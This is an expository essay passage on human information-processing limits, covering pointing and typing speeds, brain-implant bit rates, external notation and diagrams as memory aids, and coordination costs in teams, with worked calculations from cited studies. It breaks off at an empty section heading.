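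One commenter distinguished tools from AI by saying that a computer mouse left in a room overnight won't write Windows XP. Existing computers make better ones easier to build, but the work also takes factories, money and tens of thousands of hours of skilled labor. A self-improving AI could in principle supply the labor itself. Another participant asked why such an AI should be so much more autonomous than a team with good tools, since it too might depend on factories and other people's discoveries. Engelbart's history doesn't resolve this question, because his tools needed a person to operate them.

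## How much information keyboards, pointing devices and brain implants can carry

Premise 2 also covers the connection between a person's brain and her tools. A better connection would make people faster if they think much faster than they can type, point or speak, but it would help much less if the slow stage is in the brain.

### Pointing at a target

In 1954 the psychologist Paul Fitts measured how long people take to move a hand to a target. In a common modern form, Fitts's law gives the time as

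T = a + b log₂(D/W + 1)

where D is the distance to the target, W is its width, and a and b are constants fitted to the data. The logarithm is the index of difficulty, measured in bits. As Vertegaal and colleagues point out, it has the same form as the Shannon–Hartley formula for a noisy channel, with distance as the signal and target width as the noise.

*Evaluation of Mouse, Rate-Controlled Isometric Joystick, Step Keys, and Text Keys* (Card, English and Burr, 1978) applied the law to the mouse, which was developed in Engelbart's laboratory. Volunteers pressed the space bar, reached for a device and selected a highlighted word or phrase on a screen. They practiced with each device for four to six hours, until most of them had stopped improving. The results come from only four people, as the researchers excluded a fifth who was much slower.

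A selection took 1.66 seconds on average with the mouse, 1.83 with a joystick, 2.26 with keys that jumped by word, line or paragraph, and about 2.5 with arrow keys. The mouse also had the lowest error rate, at 5 percent. Once the hand was on the mouse, the time in seconds was

T = 1.03 + 0.096 log₂(D/W + 0.5)

with 0.5 in place of 1, an older version of the law. Suppose the target is a single character, 0.246 centimeters wide and 8 centimeters away. D/W is 32.5, so the difficulty is about 5 bits and the movement takes 1.03 + 0.48, or 1.51 seconds. Doubling the distance adds one bit, and therefore only a tenth of a second.

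Each extra bit adds 0.096 seconds to a mouse movement, a rate of 10.4 bits per second. This rate excludes the fixed second for adjusting the grip and pressing the button, though writers often quote it as the information rate of the mouse. With that second included, a person transmits 5 bits in 1.51 seconds, or 3.3 bits per second.

People pointing with a stylus or a finger need about 0.08 seconds per bit. Card and colleagues therefore calculated that an ideal pointing device would be at most about 5 percent faster than the mouse. Their example divides centimeters by characters, and in consistent units the gain is about 6 percent. Shortening the fixed second would save far more time than improving the rate per bit.

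Card and colleagues concluded that the limit on pointing speed comes from how the brain uses vision to guide the hand. The similar rates for the mouse, stylus and finger show that the mouse adds little delay. They are weaker evidence that the brain sets the limit, because people move all three with the same arm. Card and colleagues allowed for one exception, a device that reduces the information a person has to process. For example, a cursor that jumps to the nearest link makes every link a wider target.

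### Typing, chords, dictation and prediction

Text is better for comparison because people can produce it with their fingers or their voices. The table below uses the earlier convention of one bit per character and five characters per word, so 12 words a minute equals one bit per second.

| Method | Words per minute | Bits per second |
|---|---|---|
| Phone keyboard with correction and suggestions, average | 36 | 3.0 |
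| Full keyboard, average | 51 | 4.3 |
| Full keyboard, very good typist | 120 | 10.0 |
| Dictation at a comfortable narration pace | 160 | 13.3 |
| Chorded steno machine, American certification speed | 225 | 18.8 |

Engelbart's keyset, a chord keyboard, has five keys that can be pressed in 31 combinations, so one stroke can carry almost five bits. Court reporters use a larger chord keyboard on which one stroke can record a whole syllable or word. To earn the standard American certification, they have to keep up with testimony at 225 words a minute. This is nearly twice the speed of a very good typist, so the ordinary keyboard does limit how fast skilled typists can write.

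But the gain is less than twofold, takes years of training, and applies to transcribing other people's speech, not to composing. Dictation is also slower in use than its figure in the table, which leaves out pauses to think and time spent correcting errors.

Predictive text saves key presses, but the words it predicts best carry the least information. After "Thank you for your" a phone may suggest "help," which saves the writer four letters that a reader could almost have guessed. The writer also has to read the suggestion and decide whether to accept it. In a 2019 study of phone typing by Palin and colleagues, with about 37,000 volunteers, people who used automatic correction tended to type faster, while those who used word suggestions tended to type more slowly. Slow typists may be more likely to use suggestions, so this doesn't prove that suggestions slow people down.

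### Scoring a cursor moved by the brain

A brain–computer interface lets a person control a computer without using their muscles. In the fastest systems, surgeons place electrodes in a part of the brain that controls movement. When the person tries to move a hand or speak, the electrodes record the activity of nearby neurons, and a decoder, a program trained on that person's signals, turns this activity into cursor movements or words.

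Neuralink, the implant company that Elon Musk co-founded, measures cursor control with a game called Webgrid. One square in a grid lights up, and the player has to move the cursor to it and click. The usual formula for such tasks is

rate = log₂(N − 1) × (correct − wrong) / time

where N is the number of squares. A grid of 30 by 30 has 900 squares, so each correct click counts for 9.8 bits. A player who makes 62 correct clicks and 2 wrong ones in a minute scores 9.8 bits per second. A score of about ten therefore means one correct click per second.

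Brain implant scores have risen quickly. Popular Science's *39% of electrodes work after second ‘successful’ human Neuralink implant* reports that three volunteers in a Stanford trial reached 1.4, 2.2 and 3.7 bits per second in 2017. Tesla Mag's *Neuralink* (2026) reports that by January 2026 several Neuralink participants had reached 8 to 10 bits per second, the range the company gives for able-bodied people using a mouse. One of them, Nick, passed 10 within his first week. These are the company's own figures. ElonX's *How does Neuralink measure the performance of its interface?* gives the best score inside the company as 17.1 bits per second on a 35-by-35 grid, or about 1.7 correct clicks a second.

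### Scoring decoded speech

A speech implant has no grid, so its score depends on how one counts the words. On October 28, 2026, Neuralink announced that a participant in its speech trial had reached 75 words a minute in the first week. According to *«Телепатия»* (2026), the system got 5.8 percent of words wrong with a 125,000-word vocabulary.

At one bit per character, 75 words a minute is 6.3 bits per second. For the same participant and implant, the rate rises to 21 bits per second if one treats all 125,000 words as equally likely, like the squares in Webgrid, because each word then carries 16.9 bits.

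Cursor scores and speech scores aren't comparable because cursor targets are chosen at random, so one target doesn't help predict the next. Speech is predictable, and decoders use that to correct mistakes. A player who scores ten bits per second in Webgrid at one click a second would write 12 words a minute by picking letters from an on-screen keyboard at the same speed. The convention for text counts one bit per letter, so her rate would be one bit per second.

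The main results for text and speech, all at one bit per character, are as follows.

| Implant | Words per minute | Bits per second | Who reported it |
|---|---|---|---|
| Attempted handwriting, 2021 | 18 | 1.5 | University researchers |
| Attempted finger typing, 2026 | 22 | 1.8 | University researchers |
| Imagined finger typing, 2026 | up to 40 | 3.3 | Neuralink |
| Attempted speech, 2023 | 62 | 5.2 | University researchers |
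| Attempted speech, 2026 | 75 | 6.3 | Neuralink |

El Español's *La telepatía de Elon Musk coge forma* (2026) notes that Neuralink's speech result of 75 words a minute has no scientific or regulatory certification, whereas some other teams publish peer-reviewed papers. Even if the result holds up, that speed is about half the pace of comfortable narration.

In the university typing trial, participants tried to move their fingers as if typing on an ordinary keyboard, and a language model corrected the resulting letters. Brown University's *Brain computer interface enables rapid communication for two people with paralysis* (2026) reports that the faster of the two participants got only 1.6 percent of words wrong and that 30 sentences were enough to calibrate the system. According to Scientific American's *Brain implant allows people who are paralyzed to type using their thoughts*, this participant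 had a spinal cord injury and could still speak. Dictation would probably be several times faster for this person than the implant.

Many candidates for speech implants can't rely on their own voices. A 68-year-old Michigan woman with motor neuron disease became the first participant in a trial by Paradromics, a Neuralink competitor. News India Times' *She lost her voice* explains that her implant uses more than 400 electrodes to detect the sounds she is trying to make, such as "p," and that software assembles them into words and sentences. Paradromics (2026) announced in September that she had answered open-ended questions and talked to her grandchildren on the phone. The implant helps her a great deal even if it never becomes faster than ordinary speech.

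### The 200-bit device

Paradromics has also published a much higher estimate, of more than 200 bits per second, for its own implant. In *Information transfer rate exceeds 200 bits/second in a high-density intracortical brain-computer interface*, Perkins, Trumpis and colleagues (2026) compare this with estimates of about 10 bits per second for electrodes on the brain's surface and 1 for electrodes inside blood vessels.

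A decoder gives more reliable answers if it collects signals for longer, but this adds delay. Paradromics reports over 200 bits per second with a total delay of 56 milliseconds, and over 100 bits per second with a delay of 11 milliseconds. The shorter delay would suit a robotic arm, because the user has to correct the movement while it is under way.

The company describes these rates as 10 to 20 times higher than those in the BrainGate and Neuralink trials. But its figure comes from a preclinical benchmark of how much information the device can extract from brain tissue, whereas the trials measured how much a person managed to express. A device that can extract more information doesn't by itself make a person express more.

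### A headband against a mouse

Devices outside the skull are far slower. Pino, Vrailas and Kouroupetroglou (2026), in *Comparison of Point-and-Click Performance Between the Brainfingers BCI and the Mouse*, tested 48 people without disabilities on a commercial headband that moves a cursor using signals from the forehead. Most of these signals come from muscles and eye movements, with a small contribution from the brain, so the headband is only partly a brain–computer interface. Users clenched their jaws to click, tensed or relaxed their foreheads to move the cursor up and down, and glanced sideways to move it left and right.

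Pino and colleagues divided the difficulty of each movement, in bits, by the time it took. They calculated difficulty from where people actually clicked, so scattered clicks lowered it. People averaged 0.35 bits per second with the headband and 6.03 with the mouse when the targets were along a line, and 0.43 and 5.17 when they were in a circle. At the rates for targets along a line, a three-bit movement takes half a second with the mouse and almost nine seconds with the headband.

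The comparison favors the mouse because the volunteers knew computers well and had only about an hour's training with the headband. More practice would probably narrow the gap, but the mouse was 12 to 17 times faster. The mouse's 5 to 6 bits per second and Neuralink's 8 to 10 come from different tasks and formulas, so they don't show that Nick's implant is faster than a mouse.

### The argument over Musk's claim

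In a 2018 interview that Zheng and Meister quote, Musk said that people have "a bandwidth problem" because communicating through the fingers is too slow. He presented Neuralink as a way to fix this, so that people could work in symbiosis with AI. On October 30, 2026, he wrote that within a few years "output bandwidth will vastly exceed the fastest human speech or typing." Neuralink's speech participant would have to communicate three times as fast just to match a court reporter.

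Zheng and Meister predict that a brain implant would carry about ten bits per second. They use the term "Musk illusion" for the belief that people think much more in each second than they can express. A person could do or think any one of about 1,000 things in the next second. Because each is available, she feels as though she could do them all at once, but she can only do them one after another.

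Serruya (2026), in *From a surgeon's stroke to a third hemisphere*, makes a similar objection from neurology. Adding electrodes doesn't speed up the brain, just as adding USB ports to a computer doesn't speed up its processor. Most neurons fire fewer than about 200 times a second, and connecting them to a faster machine doesn't change that. This limit alone doesn't settle the matter, since billions of slow neurons working in parallel could still produce a fast stream. Serruya proposes connecting patients to additional brain-like circuits, biological or artificial, that would do some of the processing. If a healthy person had such a system, it would change the core reasoner and get around premise 2, which a faster connection could not do. At present, the proposal is a plan for experiments on restoring function after a stroke.

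In *The Speed of Human Thought, and Its Implications for Brain-Computer Interfaces*, Matt Angle, the chief executive of Paradromics, accepts that human behavior runs at 10 to 50 bits per second and defends high data rates on other grounds. He might have been expected to side with Musk, since his company sells bandwidth.

One technical reason to want more electrodes is that an implant has to record a lot of brain activity to recover a few bits of intention, just as a speed camera needs a sharp picture to read a license plate number only a few characters long. This reason is sound even if the electrodes recover no more than ten bits per second.

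Angle's other reasons concern what it is like to use the device. Zheng and Meister suggest that most paralyzed people can still speak, so they could direct a robot with a few words, such as "sip beer," and avoid surgery. Angle replies that many of them want to move the arm themselves. He imagines a carnival game in which a player throws a basketball into the left hoop if a screen shows a cat and the right hoop if it shows a dog. Each picture calls for a one-bit decision. A player could win by telling a robot "left" or "right," but she would miss out on throwing the ball, which is the fun of the game. This example doesn't support the claim that people could think or decide faster with an implant.

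### Recording, decoding and meaning it

Much of the disagreement arises because people use "bandwidth" for different quantities. Jiang separates three. Interface capacity is how much neural activity the hardware can record. Decodable states are the distinctions that software can reliably find in the recording. The third is what the person can recognize and confirm as her own expression.

An implant's decoder might detect a word that someone is about to say, but it might also detect one that she is reading, has just rejected or is trying not to think about. Suppose a colleague asks what she thinks of his plan, and the implant detects "terrible," "promising" and "expensive." All three words are active in her brain, but only she can decide that her answer is "promising but expensive." Sending all three would be faster but would not communicate that answer.

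Better recording can therefore increase the number of candidates waiting for the user's approval. If she has to read each sentence before it is sent, she is limited by ordinary reading speed, which is 238 words a minute, or about 20 bits per second. She could let the system send words without checking them, but it would then sometimes say things she didn't intend. Jiang expects large early gains for people with damaged nerves or muscles, then smaller ones as forming and confirming intentions becomes the slowest step.

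Jiang adds an argument from evolution. Mammal brains vary several thousandfold in volume, but their main rhythms have kept similar frequencies. One possible reason is that the brain has to stay in time with muscles, whose chemistry is much the same across mammals. If so, it would be surprising if the brain formed intentions orders of magnitude faster than the body could act on them. The argument is suggestive, but it concerns the timing of brain activity, and a slow rhythm could in principle carry many bits per cycle.

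Current implants can't settle the dispute, because nearly all of them decode attempted movement. People attempt to say a sentence at roughly the pace of speech, so the decoder gets words at that pace too. Unsurprisingly, the best cursor implants match a mouse's scores, and the best speech implants are still slower than a voice. These results fit Zheng and Meister's prediction but don't yet test it.

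### How to look for a faster stream

A convincing test of how much information a brain implant can carry would need material that the experimenter can check and that neither the senses nor a language model could supply. Otherwise, an implant in a visual area could score thousands of bits per second by reading out what the participant sees, and a good language model could inflate the score by completing the participant's sentences.

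For ordinary text, one can calculate how much information a brain recording adds by subtracting the language model's share. If the model's uncertainty is one bit per character without the recording and 0.1 bits with it, the recording contributes 0.9 bits per character, or 5.6 bits per second at 75 words a minute.

A memorized deck of cards would make a cleaner test. The order of a shuffled deck carries 226 bits. Someone who has memorized it and recites two cards a second takes 26 seconds, a rate of 8.7 bits per second. If she can think much faster than she can speak, a decoder should be able to recover the order in far less time as she goes through the deck silently. At 100 bits per second, it would take 2.3 seconds. To show that the decoder is following her intentions and not just reading a stored memory, the experimenter could tell her before each run which suit to leave out. She would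 have to sustain the rate over many decks to show that it wasn't just a short burst.

Success would show that people can recall things faster than they can say them, but not that they can decide faster. Showing that would require the same person to solve new problems, such as chess puzzles, faster through the implant than by voice, with no loss of accuracy and no help from the software. Failure would be harder to interpret, because the electrodes might have missed the relevant neurons. Volunteers like the typist with the spinal cord injury would suit both tests, since they have an implant and can still talk.

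## Notation, paper and instruments as aids to limited attention

Premise 3 is that tools, notation and organizations only partly overcome the limits on human thought. Notation helps by moving information out of the head. An external representation is information that a person uses in thinking but keeps in the world, such as writing, a diagram or a dial. It doesn't make the brain faster, but it changes how much a person has to hold in mind.

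### Multiplying 347 by 286

Suppose a woman hears the problem 347 × 286 and has nothing to write with. She starts with the hundreds and keeps a running total. Two hundred times 347 is 69,400. Eighty times 347 is 27,760, which brings the total to 97,160. Six times 347 is 2,082, so the answer is 99,242.

The table shows how many digits she has to remember at the busiest moment of each step, not counting zeros at the end of a number. On paper, she uses the ordinary school method and keeps only the carried digits in her head.

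| Step | What she holds without paper | Digits without paper | Digits with paper |
|---|---|---|---|
| 347 × 2 (hundreds) | 347, 86, 68, 14 | 9 | 2 |
| 347 × 8 (tens) | 347, 6, 694, 272, 56 | 12 | 3 |
| Adding those two products | 347, 6, 694, 2,776 | 11 | no such step |
| 347 × 6 | 7, 6, 9,716, 18, 24 | 10 | 3 |
| Final addition | 9,716, 2,082 | 8 | 3 |

When someone multiplies 347 by 286 in her head, the hardest point comes in the second row, when she has just worked out that 8 × 7 is 56 and has to add it to 2,720. She also has to remember 347, the 6 she hasn't used yet and the 69,400 from the first step. Without trailing zeros, that is twelve digits, and most people can repeat only about seven. Even if she treats each number as one chunk, she has five, the top of Cowan's range for working memory. On paper, she never has to hold more than two small numbers in her head, such as 32 and a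 carried 5.

Both methods take nine single-digit products, so paper saves her no multiplying, but it does store the partial products for her. The columns also show her which digits stand for the same power of ten, so she can add them without thinking about place value. The school method also replaces reasoning with a routine that a child who knows the times tables can follow without understanding why it works.

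A notation can store information well but do little to help people use it. In *Representations in Distributed Cognitive Tasks*, Zhang and Norman (1994) compare 73 × 27 with LXXIII × XXVII. Both record the same two numbers, but Roman numerals have no columns for units and tens, so the school method of multiplication doesn't work on them.

### What a diagram adds to the same information

In *Why a Diagram is (Sometimes) Worth Ten Thousand Words* (1987), Larkin and Simon asked why a diagram can help when a text contains the same information. They answered with a formal model of problem solving and did not test people.

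In one problem, two weights hang in balance from ropes and three pulleys, and finding the ratio between the weights takes seven inferences. For example, if one end of a rope carries a pull of 1, the other end does too, and the pulley it runs over carries 2. The second weight is five times the first.

When the model worked from sentences, it had to search a list for the facts each inference needed, which took 138 checks. In the diagram, connected objects sit next to each other, so the model needed almost no search. It made the same seven inferences either way, so the diagram made the facts easier to find without changing the reasoning.

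The figure of 138 depends on the model reading down the list in order, whereas a person might underline every mention of a rope. The model also counts a glance at a neighboring part of the diagram as almost no work.

A geometry problem gave a larger contrast. The text mentioned lines and triangles but not most of the points, segments and angles that the proof needed. A computer version had to add 78 items to its description before the geometry could begin, and the geometry added only 10 more. Someone who draws the figure sees most of those 78 items at once. Larkin and Simon assume that seeing them takes essentially no effort, so part of the figure's advantage comes from that assumption. The assumption is plausible, since geometry proofs are hard to explain without a figure.

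### Rules that nobody has to remember

Zhang and Norman tested people on versions of the Tower of Hanoi puzzle. The player has to move three objects of different sizes from one arrangement to another. She may move only one object at a time, and it must be the largest both in the place it leaves and in the place it goes to.

Eighteen students solved three versions of the puzzle in random order. With oranges on plates, they had to remember all three rules. With rings on poles, they couldn't take a ring from underneath another, so they had to remember only the first and third rules. With full cups of coffee, they couldn't move a cup that had another on top of it, and placing a small cup on a larger one would spill the coffee, so they had to remember only the first rule. The legal moves were the same in all three versions.

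The oranges were clearly harder than the coffee cups, whether Zhang and Norman measured time, moves or errors. The rings came in between, though the difference between rings and cups could be due to chance. Every error broke a rule that the student had to remember, even though they had all recited those rules twice without a mistake before starting. This is partly because the poles make some other errors impossible. But no student spilled the coffee, even though that was possible.

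One explanation is that checking a remembered rule uses working memory that the student also needs for planning. The cups may also have helped by suggesting a good strategy. In 16 of 18 games with coffee, students moved the smallest cup to its destination first, which leaves a much easier puzzle. They did the same in 11 games with oranges and 10 with rings. The experiment can't separate the two explanations.

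In another experiment, 36 students solved versions of the puzzle that used position, size or color to represent its parts. They were generally faster and made fewer errors with position. This fits the heavy use of position in columns, graphs and dials.

### Turning a piece in order to see it

People also rearrange things briefly to make thinking easier. Kirsh and Maglio (1994), in *On Distinguishing Epistemic from Pragmatic Action*, studied this in Tetris, a video game in which players turn and shift falling pieces to complete rows. Pieces arrive in random orientations, so one with four orientations should need 1.5 quarter turns on average to put in place. Players turned such pieces more than that despite being in a hurry, and sometimes began before they could have decided where the piece should go.

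Kirsh and Maglio call a move of this kind an epistemic action, meaning its main purpose is to make thinking faster, easier or more reliable. They call a move that brings the player physically closer to the goal a pragmatic action.

Their best evidence comes from the moment a piece enters the screen, when only part of it shows. Turning it reveals the rest 150 to 300 milliseconds sooner. Players were more likely to turn a piece early when neither its visible part nor its column identified it. A player who only wanted to start placing the piece sooner would have no reason to favor those cases.

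Kirsh and Maglio also argue that players turn pieces on the screen to avoid turning them in their heads. They estimate that a quarter turn takes as little as 0.1 seconds on the screen and 0.8 to 1.2 seconds in the head. This comparison is weaker because the second figure comes from a pilot test in which three players judged whether two shapes matched, and it appears to include the time to recognize the shapes and press a button. The players' average reaction times stayed between about 0.6 and 1.3 seconds as the angle between the shapes grew from 0 to 180 degrees. If the increase was steady, a quarter turn added at most 0.35 seconds. Kirsh and Maglio allow about 0.3 seconds for choosing and making the turn on the screen. On these figures, turning a piece on the screen saves little time, but the player doesn't have to hold a picture of it in mind while turning it.

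In *Epistemic Action Increases With Skill*, Maglio and Kirsh found that as people learned the game, they got faster but also undid a larger share of their moves. This suggests that the extra moves were not mistakes, since mistakes should become rarer with practice.

### How a cockpit remembers its speeds

An airliner slowing to land has to extend flaps and slats from its wings to get more lift at low speed. Each setting has a minimum safe speed, which depends on the plane's weight. *How a Cockpit Remembers Its Speeds* (Hutchins, 1995) describes how the crew of one type of jet keeps track of these speeds.

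Before the busiest part of the descent, the crew finds the card that lists the speeds for the plane's weight. The pilots then mark those speeds with small movable pointers, called speed bugs, on the rim of each airspeed dial. During the approach, the pilot can see at a glance whether the needle is above or below the next bug, without recalling or comparing numbers. The two pilots have separate dials, so each can also check the other's settings.

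The card stores the speeds, the bugs show how those speeds compare with the current speed, and the procedure replaces calculation with a routine. The crew also does most of the work early, when it has time to spare.

Hutchins treats the pilots and their instruments as a single system that remembers. This approach, called distributed cognition, studies thinking as something spread across people and objects. According to *Distributed Cognition* (2000), even a complete theory of individual memory would not be enough to explain how the cockpit's memory works. The study describes a procedure and doesn't measure how many errors the speed bugs prevent.

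Such a system computes in the plain sense that it turns a weight into a set of speeds, and an observer can follow the information from card to speech to pointer. One can accept this and still think that nothing in the cockpit has a mind except the pilots.

### Whether a notebook can be part of a mind

In "The Extended Mind" (1998), the philosophers Andy Clark and David Chalmers imagine Otto, a man with Alzheimer's disease who writes everything he needs to know in a notebook he always carries. When he wants to visit a museum, he looks up its address, while Inga, who has an ordinary memory, recalls it. Clark and Chalmers argue that the notebook does for Otto what memory does for Inga. In their view, if Inga had a belief about the address before she recalled it, then Otto had one before he looked it up, and part of his mind is in the notebook.

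"The Extended Mind" does not count everything a person could look up as part of that person's mind. Otto, its example of a man who uses a notebook as his memory, always has the notebook with him, consults it easily and trusts what it contains without checking. A library book that he might borrow next week would not meet these conditions.

Fred Adams and Ken Aizawa objected to the extended mind in *The Bounds of Cognition* (2001), arguing that close interaction between a mind and an object doesn't make the object part of the mind. The marks in Otto's notebook have meaning only because people have agreed how to read them, whereas they think at least some of what happens in a brain has meaning without any such agreement. Human memory also has patterns that a notebook lacks, such as better recall for the first and last items on a list. Defenders of the extended mind reply that a Martian whose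 memory lacked these patterns could still remember things.

Whether Otto's notebook is part of him matters for what counts as a mind, but it makes little difference to the limits on thought. Including the notebook would change the boundary between his core reasoner and his tools, but he would still have to take it out, find the page and read it.

### What external aids cost

Looking things up takes time. A 20-word note takes about five seconds to read, and the reader has to find it first. The search may also interrupt the thought that made her want the note.

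A notation also takes time to learn. Xie and Alanwar report that a 20-year-old native speaker of American English knows about 42,000 words, after taking in at least 30 million words of speech and text. They compare language to a shared technical standard, which takes each member effort to learn once but almost none to use afterwards. Diagrams also have to be learned. Larkin and Simon suggest that physics students who refuse to draw them may lack the rules for making inferences from them, in which case the diagrams are useless to those students.

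People can also remember less of what they store elsewhere. Evan Risko and Sam Gilbert reviewed the evidence in *Cognitive Offloading* (2016), using that term for physical actions that reduce the mental demands of a task. In one experiment, Betsy Sparrow and colleagues had volunteers type trivia facts into a computer. Those who believed the computer would save the facts recalled fewer of them than those who believed it would erase them.

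Recording information instead of remembering it can be worthwhile. Benjamin Storm and Sean Stone found that people who saved one file before studying another remembered the second one better. But notes can get lost, and a person who has neither of two related facts in mind may not notice the connection between them.

### Any notebook has one reader

Adding notebooks increases how much text a person can store, but not how fast they can read it. A 200-page notebook with 300 words on each page takes 4.2 hours to read, so a thousand of them take 4,200 hours, or about two years of full-time work.

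An index helps a reader a great deal when she needs one fact, because she can skip nearly everything else. It helps less when a decision depends on many pages. Forty relevant pages take 50 minutes to read however quickly she finds them, and she can compare only a few points at a time unless she makes more notes. A summary would be shorter, but somebody has to write it and she has to decide whether to trust it.

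### Whether a small memory leads to better ideas

Limited working memory may have a benefit. Aenugu (2026) argues in *Mathematics for and by Human Cognition* that it pushes mathematicians to invent better abstractions, and she supports this with a formula for how much work a search takes.

Suppose a person is looking for one of N concepts. If she has to go through them one by one, the cost grows in proportion to N. Now suppose she can consider only C at a time, so she sorts them into groups of C, then into groups of groups. The number of levels is log_C N, and she examines up to C options at each, so the cost grows in proportion to

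C log_C N

With 4,096 concepts, the formula gives these results.

| Options in each group (C) | Levels | Options examined, at most |
|---|---|---|
| 2 | 12 | 24 |
| 4 | 6 | 24 |
| 16 | 3 | 48 |
| 64 | 2 | 128 |
| 4,096 | 1 | 4,096 |

The best whole-number group size is 3, however many concepts there are, and 4 is nearly as good. Both are close to the measured size of working memory, but the saving in work comes from the grouping, and someone who could hold all 4,096 concepts in mind could also sort them into fours. A limit can lead people to look for a better method, but it can't reduce the work that the best available method takes.

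The result also assumes that she examines the options in a group one at a time. If she could take in a whole group at once, the search time would depend only on the number of levels, and larger groups would always be better.

The groups also have to suit the question. People can find a name quickly in a telephone directory, but it doesn't help them find everyone who lives on a certain street. Building the hierarchy with groups of four means handling 4,096 concepts and labeling 1,365 groups. This takes more work than searching the whole flat list once, so the hierarchy saves work only if people reuse it.

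Aenugu leaves this effort out of the search formula but includes it in a later rule. Under that rule, a person should look for a new abstraction when finding it and then solving the problem with it is expected to take less effort than carrying on. Tedium and frustration are signs that carrying on has come to take a lot of effort.

Logarithms fit this account well. John Napier, who published them in 1614, complained about the tedium of long multiplications and the errors they cause. With a later four-figure table, one can multiply 347 by 286 by looking up 2.5403 and 2.4564, adding them to get 4.9967, and looking up the number with that logarithm. The result is 99,240, which is 2 less than the exact product.

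Group theory, another of her examples, fits less well. It grew partly out of failed attempts to find a general formula for equations of the fifth degree, like the ones for lower degrees. No such formula exists, so a mathematician with unlimited memory would have failed to find it too. Aenugu acknowledges that nobody has shown boredom causes people to restructure a problem, and she doesn't try to explain how they come up with the new abstraction.

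She also suggests that AI systems without human limits may keep searching by brute force and so miss new abstractions. She cites an experiment by Zeng, Griffiths and Lake in which GPT-2, a language model from 2019, failed to invent the concept of zero but learned it quickly from a few examples. GPT-2 is far weaker than current models, so the result is weak evidence about them. Her own rule also applies to any reasoner that uses up resources when it computes. If each token costs money, an AI system has a reason to look for shortcuts, however much it can hold in mind.

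## Coordination costs when many people think together

An organization can read more in the same time by hiring more readers. One person would need 4,200 hours to read a thousand 200-page notebooks, but a thousand people with one notebook each would finish in 4.2 hours. At ten bits per second each, their combined throughput would be 10,000 bits per second.

If the notebooks deal with separate questions, the group is a thousand times faster than one person. But if they all bear on a single decision, somebody has to put the findings together. If every reader writes a one-page summary, the person deciding has to read a thousand pages, which takes 21 hours and brings the whole job to about 25 hours. The group is then about 170 times faster than one person, even without counting the time spent writing the summaries.

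If 32 group leaders each condense about 32 summaries into a page, and she reads only those 32 pages, the reading takes 5.5 hours from start to finish and the gain rises to about 760. But she now sees 32 pages instead of 200,000. One notebook might record that an inspector saw hairline cracks in a bridge in February, and another, read by someone else, that workmen repainted the bridge in March. Neither reader knows that the paint may be hiding the cracks, so both could easily leave these facts out of their summaries.

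Coordination overhead is the time that members of a group spend informing, waiting for and checking one another. It is the main reason a thousand people don't think a thousand times faster than one.

### Links between people

Fred Brooks, who managed the development of IBM's OS/360 operating system, gave the standard account of this overhead in *The Mythical Man-Month* (1975). If everyone in a group of n people has to talk to everyone else, the number of links is

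n(n − 1)/2

A group of five people contains 10 pairs, and a group of 50 contains 1,225. According to the entry *Brooks's Law* in the Jargon File, a glossary of programmers' slang, the expected benefit of splitting the work rises in proportion to the number of programmers, but the effort of coordinating them rises with the square of that number. If each pair needs to talk for 15 minutes a week, each member of the group of five spends one hour a week talking, and each member of the group of 50 spends more than 12. In a group of 161, talking would fill each member's 40-hour week.

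Brooks's law is that adding people to a late software project makes it later. In his example, three programmers have four months to finish a job, but the first quarter of it takes two months instead of one. Nine person-months of work remain and only two months are left, so the manager adds two people. One of the original three spends a month training them while the other two keep working, which leaves seven person-months of work for five people. If the work divided perfectly, they would finish 4.4 months after the project began, compared with five months for the original team. But Brooks expected redividing the work and extra testing to use up the gain.

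Brooks also considered a manager who decides that the whole schedule was too optimistic and adds six people. Effectiviology's *Brooks' Law* quotes his conclusion that the product would be worse, and finished later, than if the original three people had taken longer. Wikipedia's *Brooks's law* notes that he called the law an "outrageous oversimplification." The law applies best when the newcomers need a lot of training and the parts of the job depend on one another.

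Few organizations need every possible link. If 50 people work in a hierarchy where everyone except the head has one boss, 49 links connect them all. Modular design keeps more direct contact. Designers split a product into parts that meet at a few agreed points, called interfaces, and give each part to a team. Ten teams of five have 100 links inside the teams and 45 between the team leaders, or 145 in all. This works if the designers choose the interfaces well at the start. If an interface has a fault, people from several teams have to talk to each other to fix it.

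### Waiting, checking and conflicting aims

People can delay one another even when they hardly need to talk. A tester, for example, has to wait for a program to be written. If a tenth of a job has to be done in sequence, Amdahl's law limits the speedup to tenfold, however many people join. Group discussion adds another bottleneck because only one person can speak at a time. In 1958 Taylor, Berry and Block found that four people working separately came up with nearly twice as many different ideas as four people in a room together. Diehl and Stroebe later traced much of this loss to waiting for a turn to speak.

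Checking each other's work is another cost. A person knows which parts of her own work she rushed, but her colleagues have to go through it to find out.

Conflicting aims would cause losses even if talking and checking took no time or effort. In *The Division of Labor, Coordination Costs, and Knowledge*, Becker and Murphy (1994) point out that people have more reason to shirk when they receive a smaller share of what the team produces. A specialist whose part is essential can also withhold it to get a larger share.

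The best-known measurement of losses in groups comes from the 1880s, when the French engineer Max Ringelmann compared how hard men pulled a rope alone and together. Two men reached 93 percent of their combined individual strength, three reached 85 percent, and eight reached only 49 percent.

In 1972 the psychologist Ivan Steiner proposed a general formula in which a group's actual productivity is its potential productivity minus its process losses. Some of those losses come from poor coordination, such as pulling a rope at different moments, and some from weaker motivation. In 1974 Ingham and colleagues separated the two by having blindfolded volunteers pull alone while believing that others were pulling behind them. The volunteers had nobody to coordinate with, but they still pulled about 15 percent less hard when they thought they had two companions. Rope-pulling is a poor model of thinking,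 though, because everyone does the same simple task and nobody has to understand anyone else's part.

### The best size for a team

Ringelmann's men also had nothing to gain from specializing. A surgeon who operates every day is better at it than a doctor who operates twice a year, and this kind of gain can outweigh the losses. Becker and Murphy write the net output of each team member as

y = B(H, n) − C(n)

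where n is the size of the team, H is general knowledge, B is the benefit of specializing and C is the cost of coordinating. Both B and C grow with n. The best size is the one at which adding a member would raise the cost by as much as the benefit.

Suppose, with invented numbers, that in a team of n people each member produces B = 10√n before coordination costs, and the coordination cost per member is C = n. A person working alone has a net output of 9. The best team size is 25, where each member's net output is 25 and the team produces 625, compared with 225 if the same people worked separately. In a team of 100, coordination uses up everything the members produce. If clearer contracts or better communications halve the cost, the best size rises to 100 and the net output per member to 50. More knowledge also favors larger teams. If it raises B to 12√n and the cost stays at n, the best size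 rises from 25 to 36.

A team can therefore produce more than its members would produce separately, although none of them thinks faster. How far specialization can go depends on the work. Most pediatricians don't specialize in one childhood disease, because parents often don't know what is wrong with a child and would have to visit several specialists to find out. Becker and Murphy expect more specialization in childhood cancer and liver disease, which take extensive knowledge to detect and treat.

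### Passing hard problems upward

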